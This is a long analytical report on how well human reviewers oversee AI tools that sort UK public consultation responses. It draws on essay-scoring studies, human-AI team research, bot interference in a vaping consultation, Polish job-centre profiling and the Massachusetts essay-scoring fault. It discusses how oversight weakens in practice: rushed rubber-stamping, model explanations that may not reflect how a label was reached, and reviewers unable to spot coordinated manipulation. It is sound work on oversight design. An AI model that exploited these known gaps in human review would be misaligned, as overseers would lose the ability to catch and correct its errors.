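Only some of these changes correct a mistake. On Station Road, splitting theme A into reaching the shops by car and crossing the street safely makes the list more useful, because the council could meet the first concern with a permit scheme and the second by closing the road. A reviewer who knows what the council can do will see the point of the split more easily than one who knows only the responses. Dropping a theme for being too specific is riskier, because it could remove a point like the August traffic count.

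A mistake in the list of themes can also affect many responses. The department cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which a language model wrote the themes and a separate step mapped them to responses. Measured against people who had done both jobs themselves, the best F1 score was only 0.45, partly because a theme missing from the list cannot be ticked for any response. A reviewer may therefore improve thousands of marks by adding one theme, but only one by correcting a tick. This supports the department's decision to concentrate its reviewers on the list.

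Individual marks still contain errors that people can easily catch by reading the response. The social researchers who checked CAT's mapping found that it sometimes ticked a related theme without direct evidence in the response, and sometimes misread the respondent's sentiment. For example, if CAT ticked "trade for local shops" in a pharmacist's response because a pharmacy might lose customers, a reviewer could see that the pharmacist never mentioned trade.

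Reviewers cannot use the model's confidence to find such errors, because it is the probability of the next word, such as "True", and not the probability that the theme is present. One user suggested telling reviewers about the tool's known weaknesses so they could watch for them.

### What machines get wrong when they score essays

Essay scoring shows machine error patterns more clearly because examiners have already marked thousands of essays without seeing a model's score. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,269 student essays: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received the essay question and the marking criteria but no special training. The researchers measured agreement between model and human scores with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones.

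On two sets of essays with two human raters each, the raters' agreement with each other was 0.72. No model's agreement with either rater exceeded 0.30. On a third set, with one human score per essay, the best model reached 0.34.

The models tended to score weak essays higher than the human raters did and strong essays lower. When the researchers read the essays with the largest gaps between model and human scores, they found that many of the weak ones were short and readable but barely supported their claims. The models gave them credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human mark contained at least one apparent language error, usually in spelling. The raters overlooked these errors, while the models often lowered the score for them and mentioned them in the feedback.

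Human raters are also an imperfect standard. They tended to give longer essays higher scores, and may have been rewarding length as well as content. A machine may therefore seem to score short essays too high partly because the raters scored them too low.

A reviewer can't rely on the model's written feedback to find these mistakes. Mathew and colleagues found that the feedback generally matched the score, with more praise for high marks and more criticism for low ones. A reviewer who reads the feedback to check a doubtful mark will find a coherent case for it, so they have to read the essay itself to see that it is thin.

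Models also differ in severity. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. On 24,728 essays marked from 1 to 6, with the same short instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.39 points below the human mark on average and the larger GPT-OSS scored 1.47 below. With the full marking criteria, the gaps shrank to 0.05 and 0.68. When the models scored separate qualities of an essay, they were often harsher than people on grammar and conventions. For these separate scores, the full criteria usually made agreement with human marks worse.

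If a machine is consistently harsher or more lenient than human markers, people can correct its scores without checking every essay. They can mark a sample without seeing the machine's scores, measure the average gap and adjust all the machine's scores by that amount. Kucia and colleagues recommend this approach. They found that a very small sample is often enough to detect harshness on grammar, but that content and organisation typically need a much larger one.

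If a model marks essays 1.47 points too low on average, adding 1.47 to every score corrects the average but not the model's errors on individual essays. A thin essay that the model overrated relative to the others stays overrated by the same amount. Examiners can do more good by correcting these individual errors, particularly near the top and bottom of the scale, where the models' scores differed from the raters' in a predictable direction.

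None of these models is a current flagship. The newest in the two studies, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS, date from 2025, and GPT-5 mini was a small model even then. Mathew and colleagues found no consistent improvement across model generations, but today's strongest models may still do much better. The findings are therefore more useful as a list of errors to test for than as an estimate of how often current systems make them.

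The penalty for language errors is the most worrying pattern for consultations. A council that ranked responses by machine-scored quality could place a resident who writes English as a second language lower on the list, even if that resident had found the fault in the traffic survey. The examiners' view of short texts, however, would be a poor guide for consultations, because an essay candidate has to develop an argument at length, while the pharmacist needs only one sentence to point out that the council counted traffic in August.

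### When a pair beats both of its members

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Two of the experiments show how this can happen. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. The AI made people much more accurate, but it was most accurate without them. In the other, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. These participants knew enough about birds to use the AI's good answers and reject many of its bad ones.

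Across the whole collection, too, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to lose on tasks that involved choosing between answers. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, but there were far fewer of them.

Most of the systems in these experiments are now obsolete, so the average is weak evidence of how people work with today's language models. But the pattern fits the formula for useful review, and as models improve, a typical reviewer will do harm on more tasks. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is, or which of its answers to doubt, may partly remedy this. People did better with such information in later studies by Bhattacharya and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues.

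A reviewer who is no better than an AI at reading a text may still have information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with radiologists reading chest X-rays, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so.

The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, and treated them as independent evidence even though the AI had looked at the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

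Reviewers can make both kinds of mistake in argument evaluation. They may reject a stance label that is more reliable than their own reading. They may also become more certain that theme A applies because the machine ticked it too, even though both relied on the same sentence about prescriptions.

The benefit of context should also carry over to consultations, where an official may know how the council ran its survey, what the law allows and which promises the council made last year. But people could lose this advantage if models get the same context. CAT already receives background on each consultation, and the council could give a model the whole traffic survey. A person adds the most where the relevant knowledge isn't written down, or where the institution hasn't given it to the model.

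The researchers could grade the radiologists' diagnoses against an expert panel's judgement. The comparison is limited because three important decisions in a consultation have no such standard, and counting themes doesn't settle any of them.

### Whether a rare argument matters

A point that one person in 5,000 makes has a frequency of 0.02%, whether it is a joke or identifies a fatal flaw in the council's evidence.

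Machines can help find such points. Besides its list of golden insights, CAT has an optional step that flags unusual responses, and teams can set it to look for concrete proposals, technical expertise or disability perspectives. HyEnA serves a similar purpose by choosing varied opinions for people to read.

The search is still incomplete. In the national transport strategy pilot, about one in six of the final golden insights was not on CAT's original list, though some of these may have come from splitting or rewording. If reviewers found new rare points in the sample they read, the responses they didn't read probably contained more.

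The importance of the pharmacist's remark depends on facts outside the response. A reviewer could ask the council's traffic team whether the survey covered only August, whether school traffic uses Station Road, and whether a higher count would change the plan. If the answers would alter the decision, the remark matters even though nobody else made it. A model with access to the survey could answer the first question and perhaps the second, but the council has to answer the third.

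Human reviewers, like the AI, need a criterion for separating a golden insight from a main theme. Some CAT users asked the Department for Transport for clearer guidance on this. Without it, two reviewers may keep different points for reasons neither can explain.

### Whether a submission is genuine

In late 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and excluded 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

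Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*. They used published reports and material that the Department of Health and Social Care released under freedom of information law. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes their paper as the first peer-reviewed study to show large-scale bot interference in an official consultation on health policy.

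The exclusion reversed the result. If every response had been counted, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the paper. Among the responses the department accepted, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

The department caught the excluded responses by scrutinising the data rather than by reading the answers. The responses were all multiple-choice, so a reviewer checking themes in the free-text boxes would never have come across them, and any one of them would have looked like any other opponent's form. But the department noticed that the data did not fit the path a person would take through the questionnaire. Many responses were also duplicates that arrived at high speed from a small number of internet addresses. Software can find such patterns much faster than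 a person can, but people had to decide that they amounted to fraud and that the responses should not count.

Maani and Gilmore could not check that decision. The department has not disclosed its exact detection methods, and it withheld technical data about the responses, citing legal exemptions. Still, a few mistaken exclusions would not easily explain the reversal. If every accepted respondent answered the question, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,200, and nearly a fifth of the excluded responses would have to come from genuine opponents to reverse the majority.

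The Guardian described the culprits as AI bots, but Bot Mutiny reports that the paper does not identify who sent the responses or what technology produced them. The episode therefore doesn't show how well reviewers would recognise fluent, varied fakes written by a language model. Maani told the Guardian, "What we can't catch, we don't know about." The hotel-review experiment is not encouraging on this point, since people alone did little better than a coin toss.

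Reviewers also need enough data to check responses. Ireland's health department ran a vaping consultation at about the same time and received 15,821 responses. It could not identify any of them as fraudulent because it had not collected identifying information, according to The Irish Times' *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024). It accepted at face value anyone who ticked a box saying they lived in Ireland. Reading the responses carefully could not have made up for the missing data.

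Repetition alone doesn't prove fraud, since a thousand people who send the same letter may all be real and mean it. In a UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to figures that Maani and Gilmore cite. Software can group identical letters, but officials have to decide whether to treat them as a thousand opinions, one argument with a thousand signatures, or something in between.

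### What weight an argument deserves

In the vaping consultation, officials also gave different weights to responses they accepted as genuine. Respondents had to say whether they had any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 said they did. Officials analysed these responses and summarised them in the published report but disregarded them when setting policy. They cited an international treaty that obliges the UK to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

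Counting themes could not have produced the rule against considering views from respondents with tobacco links, but the rule had a gap. The questionnaire did not ask about links to the vaping industry, and the government received responses from vape retailers. The rule could therefore exclude a respondent with a distant link to tobacco while allowing the views of a shop with a direct financial interest in disposable vapes. Even among the tobacco-linked respondents, 64% of those who answered supported restrictions on disposables.

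When the government asked whether higher prices would reduce the number of young people who vape, 50.4% of respondents said no and 42.2% said yes. Ministers still saw a strong case for making vapes less affordable, because higher tobacco prices had helped to reduce smoking among children. The youngest respondents also disagreed with the majority, with about 70% of those aged 15 to 17 and slightly more of those aged 13 and 14 saying a price rise would make a difference.

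Only 248 of the nearly 27,000 members of the public and professionals who replied as individuals were in those two age groups, so their answers barely affect the overall percentage. An official may reasonably give those answers more weight because the question is about the respondents' own age group, or less because teenagers can misjudge what they and their friends would do. The tobacco evidence is a better reason for the government's conclusion than either percentage, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it by asking whether price affects vaping and smoking in the same way.

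## What weakens the reviewer once a system is in routine use?

To use the knowledge that the council's traffic survey ran only in August, a reviewer needs time to read the pharmacist's response and the authority to act on it. Even a careful reviewer can have too little of both once an institution relies on a tool every day.

### Nineteen seconds per response

In the evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), reviewers took a median of 19 seconds per response and finished 78% of responses in under a minute. In the Scottish evaluation the median was 23 seconds. The Incubator for AI concluded that reviewers worked quickly but still took the time they needed over longer and more complex answers. Its evidence is a breakdown of responses by review time:

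| Review time | DWP: average words | DWP: average changes | Scotland: average words | Scotland: average changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 14 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 5–10 seconds | 21 | 0.39 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 10–20 seconds | 33 | 0.53 | 35 | 0.49 |
| 20–30 seconds | 44 | 0.64 | 48 | 0.81 |
| 30–40 seconds | 52 | 0.69 | 68 | 0.95 |
| 40–60 seconds | 60 | 0.72 | 90 | 0.95 |
| Over 60 seconds | 70 | 0.72 | 138 | 1.10 |

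Most adults read about four words a second, so 19 seconds was usually enough to read the response. The pharmacist's 38 words would take just under ten seconds, leaving about nine to compare them with the machine's ticks. That is enough time to notice that theme C is missing, but not to open the council's survey and check its dates.

The fastest reviews are harder to interpret. Fourteen words take about three and a half seconds to read, so a reviewer who finished in under five had almost no time left for the list of themes. Yet DWP's reviewers made two changes for every five responses in this group, whereas someone who saved each form without looking would have made none. The reviewers may have known the themes by heart, or the timings may be wrong. Consult counted the time from when a reviewer first saw one response until they saw the next, including any breaks. If a reviewer opened several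 responses in a row and then went back to edit them, the data would contain very short reviews with real changes.

In the DWP data, the average number of changes barely rose when reviews took longer than 30 seconds. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time on difficult decisions that ended with no change, and some of it may not have been reviewing time. The averages could also hide cases where a reviewer saved a long response after three seconds. Times per word for each reviewer would reveal these cases.

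These figures come from evaluations, which probably show reviewers at their most attentive. DWP's 125 reviewers handled about 840 items on average, or roughly four and a half hours' work at the median pace. They were also testing the tool, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes. Someone who does the same job for weeks after the tool has passed its test has less reason to look for them.

### Twenty-two hours for 50,114 responses

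According to the UK government, Consult sorted the responses to the Independent Water Commission in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts' time averages 1.6 seconds per response, enough to read about six words. A full check at 19 seconds per response would have taken about 264 hours.

The experts therefore cannot have read everything in 22 hours. The government's announcement does not state how many responses they read, and the Independent Water Commission does not give the size of its sample. At DWP's median pace, they would have covered about 4,200 individual answers if they spent all 22 hours checking them, or about 2,100 if the 22 hours were the combined total for two groups that read the same answers.

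The total number of responses is also a poor guide to how much there was to read. Campaigns supplied 48,345 of them, or 96%, and 970 of those followed a single template that a reviewer could read once. Only 1,769 people and organisations replied through the Commission's own online form, by email or by post. But the full questionnaire had 73 questions, so one response could contain many written answers. A complete check could have taken much less or much more than 264 hours.

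Even 264 hours would have cost only about £9,400, assuming a seven-and-a-half-hour day. This is based on the government's valuation of 75,000 days of consultation analysis at £20 million, or about £267 a day. The total is roughly 40 times the cost of using the machine, but small for a review that led to the abolition of the water regulator, Ofwat.

### Why review shrinks after a good evaluation

Officials in Scotland reviewed every response because the consultation was Consult's first live use. The UK government announced the results in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, and said there that, given the tool's accuracy in early tests, departments would soon use it on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

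The Scottish reviewers also told the Incubator for AI that they would prefer not to check all the responses, though they did not want to trust outputs that nobody had checked. They decided that they should have changed the machine's themes less, and advised other departments to trust the themes more. This advice had some support, because when they went back to responses they had labelled "Other", they often found the missing theme on Consult's original long list. But this lesson comes from one consultation, and a department that applies it to a worse list will miss more themes.

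The full review also caught problems that a reduced one might have missed. Reviewers added "Other" to 14% of responses, and in about a third of those cases they removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Without a reviewer, Consult would have recorded these people as giving no reason for their views. Consult had missed a reason in only some of these cases, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative response.

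The Department for Transport went further with CAT and made formal review of theme mapping optional. It argues that officials need only broad proportions and that staff time is more useful elsewhere. The accuracy of CAT's theme lists varied between datasets, while its mapping results looked strong. The department therefore concentrates its staff on reviewing the themes and interpreting the results for policy, which includes reading responses to choose quotations.

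The time each job takes supports this choice. Reviewing the themes takes one to five hours per question, so the six questions on driving tests would need at most 30 hours. Checking the mapping of all of the roughly 153,600 answers to those questions would take about 810 hours, at 19 seconds each.

However, the department could require much more checking and still save time. It estimates that CAT has saved about 15,000 hours of work on some 200,000 responses. Spending a minute checking each response would take about 3,300 hours, or 22% of the saving. But the estimate assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously. The department acknowledges that officials sometimes analyse only a sample when a consultation is very large, so part of the estimated saving is work that nobody would have done.

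The case for making the check optional also rests on limited evidence. Social researchers checked only 720 responses in the live pilots, 0.4% of the total, and these came from two of the four exercises. In the blind test, CAT's F1 score ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and a team that skips the check cannot know which end of that range its questions are closer to.

Changing the model adds to the uncertainty. The department found that small changes to the prompts, the model's written instructions, affected the results. Whenever it upgraded a model, it had to rewrite the prompts and evaluate the tool again. Suppose a new model applies the category "quality of the council's evidence" more narrowly and misses three in ten genuine cases, where the old one missed one in ten. If 1,000 people criticised the evidence, the reported count would be 700 instead of 900. Officials would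 underestimate the criticism and could not tell from the figure alone, because each consultation asks new questions and there is no earlier count to compare.

The responses can also change. To guard against this, DWP checked 200 responses per question after its consultation closed. At the median pace, this takes about 18 hours for all 17 questions, a small effort to protect against a mistake affecting thousands of responses. The check is worth doing because Consult's first-phase scores were much lower on DWP's campaign responses, even though these concerned the same reforms.

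### When a correction is difficult or risky

Procedures that make changes difficult also constrain reviewers. The Scottish policy staff had full authority over the list of themes, but the procedure made that authority hard to use. They discussed changes as a group, and an AI engineer then updated the list and found new example responses. Each round produced new versions of several documents. The staff had too little time with the engineers and said that each round was as difficult as the last. They also feared that the themes had to be perfect because nobody could edit them after sign-off. The Incubator for AI concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. Under such a process, policy staff elsewhere may ask for fewer changes than they can see the list needs.

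In a more extreme example, Polish job centres used an automated system between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could get. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. The system placed 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute.

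Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a German research and advocacy group. This was mainly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if they overruled the system. The Ministry of Labour had intended the profiles as advice, but it also wanted to standardise job centres' decisions, and a clerk who often overruled the system would have worked against that. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's profile.

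Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It recommended letting people appeal against their profile. Appeals would have added a second check on clerks' decisions, one that did not depend on a clerk's willingness to disagree.

The override rate may understate how much influence clerks had. One interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who expected the system to assign the wrong profile could choose a different answer before it calculated the result, and the statistics would not count this as an override.

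The rate of one in 100 cannot be applied to consultations. DWP's reviewers changed 27% of responses, but their job was to find disagreements, each change took one click, and no individual lost help as a result. The Polish clerks' reasons are more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on what the tool is used for. An official with a deadline may also lack time, and may have a manager who asks why they overruled a tool that had passed its evaluation.

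### The Massachusetts essays

Human review has also shrunk in essay scoring. From around 2016, New Jersey had a person and a machine score every piece of student writing on its state tests, and brought in a second person when the two scores differed widely. Under Governor Phil Murphy, the state relied more on the machine and moved away from scoring everything twice, according to Government Technology.

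Massachusetts has made a similar change. In 2019 people still scored all the essays in its statewide tests (MCAS), while officials told the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) that automated scoring could get results to schools sooner. By 2024, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, a machine gave the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people read 10% of them as a check. Every grade 10 essay still received two scores, one from the machine.

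In 2025 a temporary technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). That is about one essay in 540. The article gives an average of one or two students in each of 145 affected districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district, so the two figures are inconsistent unless they count different things.

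A teacher in Lowell found the problem. Massachusetts sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report discrepancies. In mid-July the teacher noticed three doubtful scores, according to a summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. Two seemed to be wrong by one or two points. The third was a 0 out of 7 for an essay the teacher thought deserved 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and had resolved the problem by early August.

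If the 2024 rules still applied and the errors were spread evenly over grades 3 to 8, people checking 10% of the essays would have read about 140 of the wrongly scored ones. It is unclear why a teacher raised the alarm instead. The fault may have arisen after the human check, or the errors may have been concentrated in batches that people did not sample. The checkers may also have corrected individual scores without anyone looking for a common cause. In a sample of up to 75,000 essays, 140 errors could easily go unnoticed among ordinary disagreements about a point or two, and they would hardly change an average agreement score. A list of the largest gaps between machine and human scores, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person, would have made the fault much easier to spot.

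This was a technical fault, not a misjudgement of an argument, so it cannot show how often a machine misreads consultation responses. But even a small error rate can affect many people when a system processes 750,000 texts, and a routine 10% check may not catch the errors. The Lowell teacher could compare each score with the essay, but consultation respondents cannot see how the machine marked their responses.

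### Two explanations for a low correction rate

A low correction rate can mean that the tool is accurate or that its reviewers are passive. Suppose two councils each use a machine to label the stance of 10,000 responses, and reviewers in both correct 2% of the labels. In the first, the machine gets 2% of the labels wrong and the reviewers catch every error. In the second, it gets 20% wrong and they catch one in ten. Both councils record the same correction rate, but the second council's results still contain 1,800 errors.

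Rereading a small sample would distinguish the two councils. If someone took 200 unchanged labels from each and judged those responses without seeing the labels, they would expect to find no errors in the first sample and about 37 in the second. At 19 seconds a response, each sample would take about an hour. Two careful readers will often choose different themes, so checking themes would also require a second person to read the same sample independently, to show how much disagreement is normal.

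The logs can also provide useful clues if the institution records more than the number of corrections:

| What to record | If the tool is accurate and reviewers are active | If reviewers are passive |
|---|---|---|
| Review time for each reviewer, relative to length | Long responses take longer | Long and short responses take about the same time |
| Correction rates of reviewers given random batches from the same consultation | Similar rates | Rates near zero for some reviewers and much higher for others |
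| Correction rate when a fault or a new model makes the tool worse | It rises | It stays the same |
| Corrections that reviewers proposed but could not make | Few | Few; many would point to a lack of authority |

None of these is conclusive alone. An experienced reviewer may be fast because they know the themes, and a reviewer who changes far more marks than their colleagues may be replacing correct marks with wrong ones. If all the reviewers are equally passive, they will change marks at similar rates. Planted errors provide a more direct test.

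The last row matters because a reviewer who has learned that a manager will refuse a correction may stop proposing it. After a few months, a log of proposals would show as little disagreement as the corrections actually made. To find out whether its reviewers had given up, an institution would have to ask them, as Panoptykon did with Polish officials.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations that rely on human review of AI decisions to use controls such as spot checks to ensure that the review takes place. Both councils would pass a spot check that confirmed only that somebody had opened and saved each record.

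## Does human review make the process more transparent and accountable?

Institutions defend human review on grounds other than accuracy. They claim that it lets outsiders see how officials reached a conclusion, makes mistakes easier to trace and challenge, gives the public a person who answers for the result, and increases trust in the process. Any of these can be true without the others. The pharmacist on Station Road might know which official signed off the council's report and still be unable to find out what happened to the August traffic count.

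### Published records

The Incubator for AI has published Consult's code, and DSIT's transparency record describes the model, each processing step, the known risks and the post responsible for the tool (the Incubator's director). The record also includes test results that are less favourable to Consult than the government's later announcements. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and the Incubator treated a senior adviser's answers as correct. The two advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70 to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult. Readers can check these results against the claim, made elsewhere, that Consult is "at least as accurate and reliable as humans".

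But the record describes the tool, not what happened in any particular consultation. It dates from May 2025, when Consult had "a limited number of test users", and the pilot has since supported 38 live consultations. A resident who read the record and all the code would still not know which labels the tool had given their response, or whether a reviewer had changed them.

The Department for Transport published CAT's weak results along with its strong ones, and says it has mentioned the work in privacy notices and Parliament. At the time of the evaluation, it had drafted but not yet published a transparency record for CAT. Press coverage gives much less detail. Horton, citing the department, reported accuracy of "up to 90 percent". That figure probably comes from the live pilots, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the reviewers started from CAT's own list of themes, or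 that the blind result was 75%.

In the United States, Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. From an inventory, a commenter can learn that an agency has a tool for sorting comments, but usually not whether staff used it on a particular rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests that commenters ask the agency directly. His organisation, Governing for Impact, did so in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment, asking whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which prompts staff had entered, what the AI produced, and how staff used and checked the output. Ascher accepts that current disclosure law may not cover every use of AI.

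The prompt can matter more than anything in an inventory. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity programmes, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. A lawsuit over the cancelled grants revealed this, according to Government Executive. An inventory entry stating only that staff used AI to review grants would have left out both the test they applied and the length limit, which left almost no room for reasons.

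### The machine's reasons

Consult outputs a reason for its choice of themes, and CAT outputs an explanation for every theme it creates or merges. These explanations may not show how the tools reached their answers, although they appear to. DSIT describes the model's decision-making as "opaque" in the same record where it mentions Consult's reasons.

Both statements can be true. A language model generates its label and its reason in the same way, by producing text that is likely to follow what came before. This does not guarantee that the reason matches the calculation behind the label. Suppose Consult ticks theme A, access for older and disabled people, and the reason it gives is that the pharmacist's older customers need to collect prescriptions. That reason fits the response, but an official could test whether it explains the tick by deleting the word "older" and running the model again.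 If Consult still ticked theme A, the tick would not have depended on the customers' age. The official would need to repeat the test several times because a model's output can vary between runs. The Department for Transport averaged CAT's blind theme results over five runs for this reason.

CAT's ticks are even harder to explain because each one depends on a vote among several models, so no single model's reason could account for the result.

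A stated reason is still useful because a reviewer can check it. If it mentions prescriptions and the response doesn't, the reviewer has found a mistake. But Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, cites evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that an explanation can raise trust in an algorithm even when it has no basis in how the algorithm works.

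People, like models, invent reasons after the fact, so a reviewer's comment is an imperfect record of how they reached their judgement. But a manager can at least ask the reviewer how they would treat a similar response and hold them to the answer. A model can answer the same question, but the manager would have to run the model on many similar responses to find out whether its answer was true.

### Tracing a lost argument

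Suppose the council's final report never mentions the August count. The point could have disappeared at any of five stages, and a different record would reveal each loss:

| What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The machine never listed the quality of the council's evidence as a theme | The machine's first list |
| The policy team deleted the theme or merged it into another | The list before and after sign-off, with the team's reasons |
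| The machine left theme C unticked on the pharmacist's response | The machine's original ticks |
| A reviewer opened the response and saved it unchanged | A log of who reviewed it and for how long |
| An official left the point out of the report | Drafts, or a note of the decision |

Software can save the machine's steps automatically, but reviewers have to write down their reasons. CAT's reviewers write a comment to justify each final theme, but outsiders get only a summary of these comments. The summary notes that reviewers removed some themes as irrelevant or too specific, but it doesn't list those themes. The Incubator for AI must have kept both Consult's original ticks and the reviewers' edits in its evaluations, because it needed both to calculate F1 scores, but it published mainly totals and averages.

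Human review can make a conclusion harder to trace. If a policy team deletes a theme without recording why, an outsider cannot distinguish it from a theme that nobody raised. A council could easily fix this for the list of themes by publishing every theme it deleted or merged, with a sentence of explanation, without revealing anything about individual respondents.

The innovation foundation Nesta recommended something similar after asking the public about Consult. In *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* (July 2025), it advised departments to keep clear records of how they chose their themes and suggested that the Incubator build this into the tool. The Incubator accepted the recommendations, but its published list of planned actions does not include such a feature. Instead, the Incubator says that the teams using Consult will help shape good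 practice on record keeping.

### The person with the least control

According to Consult's transparency record, there is no appeals process because the tool "makes no decisions". It also says that anyone unhappy with how officials handled their response must go to the department that ran the consultation. For CAT, the Department for Transport says the human decision-maker remains accountable for any policy that follows.

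That is a clear answer for policy decisions, but it does not cover lost responses. A minister can answer for closing a road without ever learning that the analysis dropped an objection. The tool also decides some of what officials see, because when an official filters responses by theme, Consult's ticks determine which ones appear.

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make accountability worse. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job. Experiments in which reviewers accepted machine errors give reason to doubt that assumption. If people can't oversee the algorithms, the requirement doesn't fix a faulty tool, but makes it look safe enough to adopt. The agency and its supplier can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green has also pointed out that overseers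 are often "on a tight schedule", as Hindi reports in *Green* (2025).

Parts of this argument apply to Consult. DSIT lists the model's opacity as a risk, but its remedies are to treat the output as supplementary, combine it with expert knowledge and let users relabel themes, none of which makes the model less opaque. The Incubator told Nesta that human oversight would help protect Consult from manipulation, but a reviewer who reads one response at a time would struggle to notice a coordinated attempt to mislead the model. The Incubator planned other defences too, including having testers attack the tool to find its weaknesses.

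Green's claim that people cannot perform oversight is too strong as a general rule, since online workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of wrong digits. The claim is more convincing for errors that are not visible on the screen. Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual overseer. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human checks work, and the public would review the case before the agency adopted the tool. The Incubator has taken some steps towards this by publishing its evaluations and working with Nesta. But those evaluations measure how often reviewers changed the tool's output, not how many of its errors they caught.

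Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, though it also described systemic problems at the plant. Elish accepts that the operators made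 mistakes, but she argues that public attention settled on them even though designers had left out the gauge and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A consultation reviewer could end up in the same position. If the missing August count became a scandal, the log would record who saved the pharmacist's response with theme C unticked, but not who set the pace of 19 seconds per response or who designed the screen to display the machine's ticks before the reviewer had made any.

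However, Elish's cases are disasters that someone had to explain. A lost argument in a consultation will usually go unnoticed, so probably nobody will answer for it. Reviewers may even have an incentive to agree with the machine. The Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they overruled it, but not if they agreed with it.

Defenders of human review reply that an official who must answer for the result is better than a program that can't. That is true if the official has the power to find out what went wrong and fix it. A senior official can order a recheck, reopen the list of themes or stop using the tool. Reviewers usually can't do any of these, so it is fair to hold them responsible only for the corrections they had the time and authority to make. Green's proposal is compatible with this reply because it also holds the people who choose the tool and design the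 checks responsible.

Another reply is that the old way of analysing consultations was hardly transparent or reliable. According to DSIT, there was no standard process, and teams of civil servants or contractors read, sorted and counted responses by hand. In the Incubator's test, the two advisers agreed on the themes only 62% of the time and made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 labelled responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. A member of the public could not have traced those errors either. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has ruined an open process, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer makes the new process open.

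### What the public was asked

Nesta ran 18 sessions about Consult with 144 people in May and June 2025, half of them online and half in London, Manchester and Newcastle. Each lasted about three and a half hours. Participants watched short videos, discussed the tool's benefits and risks in small groups, and then gave their views:

| Question or statement | Positive or agree | Neutral | Negative or disagree |
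|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the use of Consult in public services | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| I value the benefits of the tool | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| The tool will benefit this public service | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 26% | 28% |
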